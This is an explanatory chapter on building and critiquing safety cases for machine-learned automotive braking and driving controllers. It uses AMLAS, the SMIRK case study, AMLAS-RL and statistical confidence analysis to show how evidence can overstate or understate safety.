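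## What does a safety case for a learned driving controller look like?

After the regression tests, developers still have to decide whether their test results, proofs and road data together justify deploying the braking system. They set out the reasons for that decision in a safety case.

### Claims, evidence and reasons for doubt

A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the brake misses fewer than 1 per cent of emergencies". The *evidence* for it might be a record of 300 emergencies on a test track without a miss. The *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, here the zero-failure calculation and a reason to believe that the 300 emergencies resemble those on the road. The *context* is the set of conditions under which the claim applies, including the operational design domain and the exact version of the network's weights.

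No single test can support a claim as large as "the brake is acceptably safe", so engineers divide it into smaller claims until they have evidence for each. Many draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Missing evidence then appears as a branch that ends in an unsupported claim. But as Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues point out, the notation covers the structure of an argument and gives little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough. Some engineers also draw the tree only after making the decisions it documents.

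A *defeater* is a reason why a claim might be false or its argument might fail. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the opposite of the claim, from undercutting defeaters, which are only reasons to doubt it. A miss rate of 5 per cent in a new series of track tests would rebut the claim above. Finding that all 300 emergencies used the same dummy in the same clothes would only undercut it, because the brake might still work for other people.

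### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for assuring machine-learning components. Developers follow it as they build a component, using a template at each stage to write one part of the safety argument. According to Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, it focuses mainly on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples.

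The right-hand column of the table shows how a Swedish research project applied the method to SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system that brakes for pedestrians. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson et al., 2022) presents the complete safety case for SMIRK's learned component, with all 34 documents that AMLAS requires.

| Stage | What developers have to show | SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which safety requirements the component has to meet, and in what surroundings | It must recognise pedestrians on a collision course and reject other objects |
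| 2. Requirements | That these translate into requirements a trained model can meet | For example, it may miss pedestrians in at most 7% of images within 50 m |
| 3. Data | That the training and test data suit the requirements | Simulated images of eight human figures and five simple shapes |
| 4. Learning | That the trained model passes the developers' own tests | 139,526 images |
| 5. Verification | That it also passes on data that played no part in development | 208,884 images, with a separate firm leading the tests |
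| 6. Deployment | That the whole system is safe with the model built in | 38 simulated driving scenarios |

If the model fails at one stage, the developers return to an earlier one. A failure in verification might mean that they need more training data, or that they set the wrong requirements.

### SMIRK's requirements and data

SMIRK uses learning only for perception. When the radar detects an object with a time to collision below 4 seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images unlike those in training, and a few written rules check that the result is physically plausible. If all the checks pass, SMIRK brakes fully. The braking decision therefore follows a written rule, so the safety case contains no evidence about learned control.

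SMIRK's operational design domain is deliberately limited to single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed. SMIRK runs only in a commercial simulator, and Borg and colleagues warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

The hazard analysis identified two hazards: missed pedestrians and "ghost braking", in which the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there. Missing a pedestrian was rated as more severe but easier for the driver to control, because the driver can still brake, whereas a driver can do almost nothing about ghost braking.

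The data came from running each human figure through the same 616 scenarios. Three figures appeared only in the development data and two only in the developers' tests. The last three, a businesswoman, a child and a road worker, appeared only in the verification data, so the model could not pass by recognising a figure it had already seen.

### SMIRK's results

The next table gives the verification results for the pedestrian detector alone and together with the anomaly detector.

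| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the complete system met every requirement, but the last row contradicts this. Their written requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1 per cent of sequences, but their results table applies a limit of 3 per cent. By the written limit, the pedestrian detector alone produces too many false detections, and the combination misses pedestrians repeatedly in too many sequences.

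The average also hides how often SMIRK missed one pedestrian figure, the road worker. The anomaly detector caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 m, and 2,546 of them involved him. If he appears in a third of the close-range images, as the identical scripts suggest, SMIRK missed him in about 8 per cent of the images that include him, which is above the 7 per cent limit. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children but not for him. The consequences could be worse than the percentage suggests, because once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps ignoring it. However, SMIRK did brake in all four driving scenarios with the road worker.

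A detection counts as correct here only if the predicted box and the true box overlap by at least half of their combined area. A badly placed box around a real pedestrian is therefore a "false detection" but would not cause a false activation, because braking would be right.

In the driving tests, SMIRK started to brake in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the car was travelling at 16 m/s when a pedestrian 20 m ahead ran towards it. The car hit the pedestrian at 15.99 m/s. A car that braked at 8 m/s² from the start would have slowed to about 3.4 m/s by impact. Borg and colleagues note that SMIRK barely reduced the speed but don't explain why. The scenario still met its pass criterion, which required only that SMIRK start to brake.

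SMIRK brakes fully about 4 seconds before a predicted collision, so in 20 of the 25 scenarios the car came no closer to the pedestrian than 12 m. This is never too early in a domain where pedestrians can't stop or turn. On a real street, many of them would have stopped at the kerb, and most of this braking would have been unnecessary. The 13 ghost-braking tests could not reveal this problem, because they used cubes, cones and similar shapes that were on a collision course. SMIRK correctly ignored them all, since it is designed for cars that have other systems for such objects. No driving test checked whether SMIRK would brake for a pedestrian whom the car was going to pass safely.

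Borg and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The simulated scenes contain little variety, and every pedestrian has the same radar signature. When a pedestrian was only partly in view, the complete system missed them in 22 per cent of images. The anomaly detector was so unreliable at close range that the developers switched it off within 10 m. Because the industrial partners feared liability, the project removed most of the records of which partner had done what. An assessor may need those records to find whoever made a decision and ask them to justify it.

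Outsiders can find these problems because Borg and colleagues published their requirements, data and results in full. Few manufacturers do so.

### Continuing assurance for a system that keeps learning

*What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) considers a system that keeps learning in use. A safety case written before release cannot cover such a system, because further learning may change its decisions.

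One proposal is to argue that the system is always in one of four conditions: working in a safe configuration, changing safely to a new one, moving safely to a fail-safe state, or already in that state. Monitors have to detect warning signs before an accident, and engineers have to update the safety case with what the monitors find. For a learned braking controller, one warning sign would be that its safety layer intervenes more and more often.

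The fail-safe state is hard to define for a brake. An ordinary car could fall back on a written braking rule and turn on a warning light for the driver. A driverless car would have to stop somewhere safe, which requires a working brake controller.

Bragg and Habli also warn that overly strict limits on what the system may learn could prevent it from discovering the safest behaviour. They suggest letting it make mistakes in simulation, but acknowledge the gap between simulation and reality. They present the argument and leave the evidence for each of the four conditions to later work. They also raise the possibility of the system writing its own safety case, an idea they call highly contentious. A braking policy that had never learned that pedestrians can turn back would probably omit that possibility from its safety case too.

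Like most learned brakes described so far, Chae and colleagues' brake has fixed weights after training, so its safety case needs no claim about learning on the road. But an update changes the weights all at once, and developers then have to show that replacing the old policy with the new one is safe.

### AMLAS-RL replaces datasets with plans

Imrie and colleagues adapted AMLAS to reinforcement learning and called the result AMLAS-RL. Because reinforcement learning usually has no fixed dataset to inspect, developers write three plans at stage 3 instead:

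- The *training plan* specifies the simulator, how each run starts and ends, and how the team will track progress.
- The *internal test plan* specifies how the developers will check the trained policy themselves.
- The *verification plan* specifies how a separate team will look for failures. The developers may not see it while they build the system.

AMLAS requires data to be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. In AMLAS-RL, these requirements apply to the simulator and the training plan. For automatic emergency braking, developers would have to show that the simulated sensor readings have the same form as real ones, that the simulated car slows down as the real one does, that training includes enough late crossings, and that the simulator covers wet roads if the operational design domain does.

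Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle and limit its time in eight unsafe zones, which could damage the goods. The policy, trained with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), receives 48 distance readings and sets the speeds of two wheels.

| | Runs | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
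|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | | At least 60% | At most 20 in any mission | At most 10% |
| Developers' test | 1,000 | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Verification, random starts | 500 | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Verification, starts near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Model checking | 5,000 | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

For the last row, the verification team described each state by a few quantities, such as the remaining energy and the distance to the obstacle. They used 5,000 runs to estimate the probability of each change of state. A program then calculated the probability of reaching the goal, the probability of a collision and the expected time in unsafe zones.

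The developers' test found no problem, but the verification team's trials showed that the vehicle had difficulty when it started 0.2 to 0.3 m from the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues concluded that it had to go back to stage 3. Random trials had included few starts at that distance, which is why a test designed by people other than the developers was valuable.

### How strong is that evidence?

The decision to send the vehicle back was right, but the tests it passed are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. A success rate of 60.2 per cent in 1,000 runs has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 57 to 63 per cent. A vehicle with a true rate of only 58 per cent would do at least this well about one time in twelve. If the true rate is 60.2 per cent, showing with 95 per cent confidence that it is above 60 per cent would take roughly 160,000 runs.

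The evidence of failure near the obstacle is also mixed. The success rate there is 57.6 per cent, but its interval runs from about 51 to 64 per cent, so the true rate could be above 60. The collision rate of 7.6 per cent seems to meet the limit, but its interval runs from about 5 to 12 per cent.

The time in unsafe zones is the clearest failure. The average was 23.48 steps, so some missions must have exceeded the limit of 20. But an average below 20 would not show that every mission met the limit. If a fifth of the missions spent 60 steps in unsafe zones and the rest spent 5, the average would be 16, almost the same as in the developers' test. The team should have reported the share of missions above 20 steps.

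The paper also contains errors that a reviewer of a real safety case would have to clear up. The model-checking formulas swap the labels for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so as printed they require a collision in at least 60 per cent of missions. The reward formula subtracts a penalty that is already negative, which would reward collisions. Both are probably printing errors, since the trained vehicle collided only occasionally. The paper also reports a collision rate of 7.56 per cent over 1,000 runs, which would mean 75.6 collisions, so at least one of those two figures must be wrong.

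All the tests used the same simulator as the training, and the example assumes that the simulator reproduces the vehicle perfectly. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the task with a physical robot, which would require them to justify this assumption.

### A safety case written after training

In *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, Sivakumar (2024) wrote a safety case for a controller that other researchers had already trained. The controller uses a variant of the deep Q-network (DQN) to drive the Quanser QCar, a model car for university research, across a junction without traffic lights where up to three other cars may be crossing.

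Sivakumar applied only stages 1, 2 and 6 of AMLAS because the controller was already finished, and she considers the other stages highly unlikely to be relevant. But stages 3 to 5 cover the training data, the learning process and the independent verification, so the safety case contains little about possible mistakes in the reward function or the training scenarios.

One requirement is that the car must avoid collisions at least 96 per cent of the time. As evidence, the safety case cites four scenarios from the original study in which the cars all crossed safely. If each counts as one independent trial, four successes show only that the collision rate is below 53 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Supporting the requirement at that confidence would take 74 independent crossings without a collision. Another requirement is that the car must perform as expected in every situation within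 its domain. Each of the other three cars has two driving styles and five possible speeds, so there are 1,000 combinations for each direction the learned car can take.

The requirements also need work. The hazard analysis lists unintended acceleration as a hazard to prevent, but none of the controller's requirements covers it. Under one requirement, the car must not cross first if it drives more cautiously than the other cars, but it doesn't know their driving styles. Someone who sets a requirement after the results are known can also easily choose one that the system already meets.

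### A short example for a learned emergency brake

The top claim of a safety case for a learned braking controller might be that "with this version of its weights, the controller is acceptably safe in cars with an attentive driver, on town roads at up to 60 km/h." The developers would have to define "acceptably safe" before testing. The 60 km/h limit is only an example.

| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs | A possible defeater |
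|---|---|---|
| The requirements cover the hazards | A hazard analysis that includes the reward function and the training scenarios, checked by outsiders | Nobody considered a pedestrian who stays hidden behind a van for longer than the policy's memory |
| The brake misses fewer than 1% of emergencies | 300 independent emergencies without a miss, drawn from the whole operational design domain | The simulated brakes respond faster than the real ones |
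| It brakes falsely at most once in 100,000 km | 300,000 km in shadow mode without a false command | The test routes had few steel plates or narrow pavements |
| The safety layer brakes if the policy fails to | A proof for the layer, and measurements of sensor error, tyre grip and brake delay | The camera loses the pedestrian, so neither the policy nor the layer reacts |
| The brake remains safe after release | Regression tests, staged releases and records of every emergency | The recorder saves data only when the brake acts, so nobody counts the emergencies it misses |

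The defeater for the second sub-claim undercuts the evidence but does not prove that the real brake is unsafe. To resolve it, engineers would measure the real brakes, correct the simulator and repeat the 300 emergencies. If the brake then missed four of them, the upper bound on its miss rate would rise from 1 to about 3 per cent, and the developers would have to retrain the policy or restrict it to lower speeds.

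If they retrain it, the evidence for the third sub-claim is also in doubt, because the 300,000 km in shadow mode were recorded with the old weights. Unlike a list of test results, a safety case should show this connection, because its context names the version of the weights that each result applies to.

The defeater for the fourth sub-claim is harder to resolve. The developers could give the layer its own radar, or measure how often the policy and the layer fail together. If they do neither, they should not count the layer as protection against camera failures.

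Even if all five sub-claims are true, the top claim follows only if together they cover everything that matters. *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing and testing safety cases, requires writers to justify the step from sub-claims to top claim explicitly. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), writers do this with a *side claim*, an additional claim that supports the step. In the example, a critic could object that no sub-claim limits how hard the car brakes in a false activation, which largely determines whether the driver behind can stop in time.

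### Confirmation bias

The people who write a safety case usually want to release the system, so they may look for supporting evidence and stop once they have enough. A defeater that nobody looks for will not appear in the safety case, and the argument may seem stronger without it.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for the method, responds by calling for an active search for defeaters. Writers of a safety case also have to consider counterclaims and build *countercases*, which argue for the opposite conclusion. For the learned brake, one team could build the strongest case it can that the brake is unsafe in the rain. If the team finds good evidence of this, the developers have to correct the fault or exclude rain from the operational design domain.

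Writers have to refute each defeater, reduce its effect or accept it openly as a *residual doubt*, according to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. This makes it harder to hide a weakness, but someone still has to judge which doubts are small enough to accept.

The search can also miss whole areas. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues note that *Assurance 2.0* has no standard way to divide a claim so that nothing gets left out. They propose reviewing each phase of development under six headings borrowed from factory quality control: people, machines, materials, methods, measurement and environment. Under "measurement", for example, an analyst of the learned brake might ask whether the recorder captures missed emergencies. The headings are useful reminders, but analysts who use them can still overlook some situations.

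### How much confidence is justified?

Critics also object that a safety case may convince its readers without showing how confident they should be. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one proposed measure, which counts the resolved defeaters. If developers have resolved nine out of ten, they write their confidence as 9|10. The measure is simple, but it doesn't account for how much each resolved defeater should raise confidence. The unresolved one might be the camera failure that disables both the policy and the safety layer, yet the team could add ten trivial defeaters, resolve them all and reach 19|20 without making the brake any safer.

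*Assurance 2.0* uses *confirmation measures*, which estimate how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. One simple measure compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. In its driving tests, SMIRK did not brake for any of the 13 simple shapes. A system that wrongly brakes for 1 per cent of such objects would pass 13 independent tests 88 per cent of the time, and one that wrongly brakes for 10 per cent would pass 25 per cent of the time. Passing all 13 tests is therefore only 3.5 times as likely for the better system.

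Confidence also falls when an argument depends on many claims. If an assessor is 95 per cent confident in each of the five sub-claims for the learned brake, and the doubts are independent, the assessor can be only 77 per cent confident that all five are true. In practice the doubts often have a common cause, such as an inaccurate simulator, which makes the calculation harder.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that confidence can't be reduced to a single measurement. Their method lets practitioners decide how much confidence a particular system needs before release. This is reasonable because a failure can do more harm in some systems than in others, but developers should agree on the threshold with an assessor before testing.

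### Independent review

Review by outsiders can reduce both problems, and standards such as UL 4600 require it. For example, a team that tested Imrie and colleagues' delivery vehicle with its own test plan found a weakness that the developers had not found in 1,000 trials.

Independent verification is not enough by itself. A separate firm led SMIRK's verification and concluded that the model met all the requirements, even though the limit in the results table was three times the one in the written requirement. The firm belonged to the same research consortium as the developers and used images from the same simulator. A reviewer who only reruns the planned tests will repeat any mistake in the plan, so the reviewer also has to compare each result with the original wording of its requirement and be free to choose new tests.

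A detailed review of a safety case takes time. Sivakumar cites a safety case for an air traffic control system that runs to more than 500 pages and refers to about 400 other documents. If reviewers can't check everything in detail, they should start with the claims that most of the others depend on. For a learned braking controller, these include the claim that the simulator is accurate, which affects the evidence about missed emergencies and any regression tests run in simulation.
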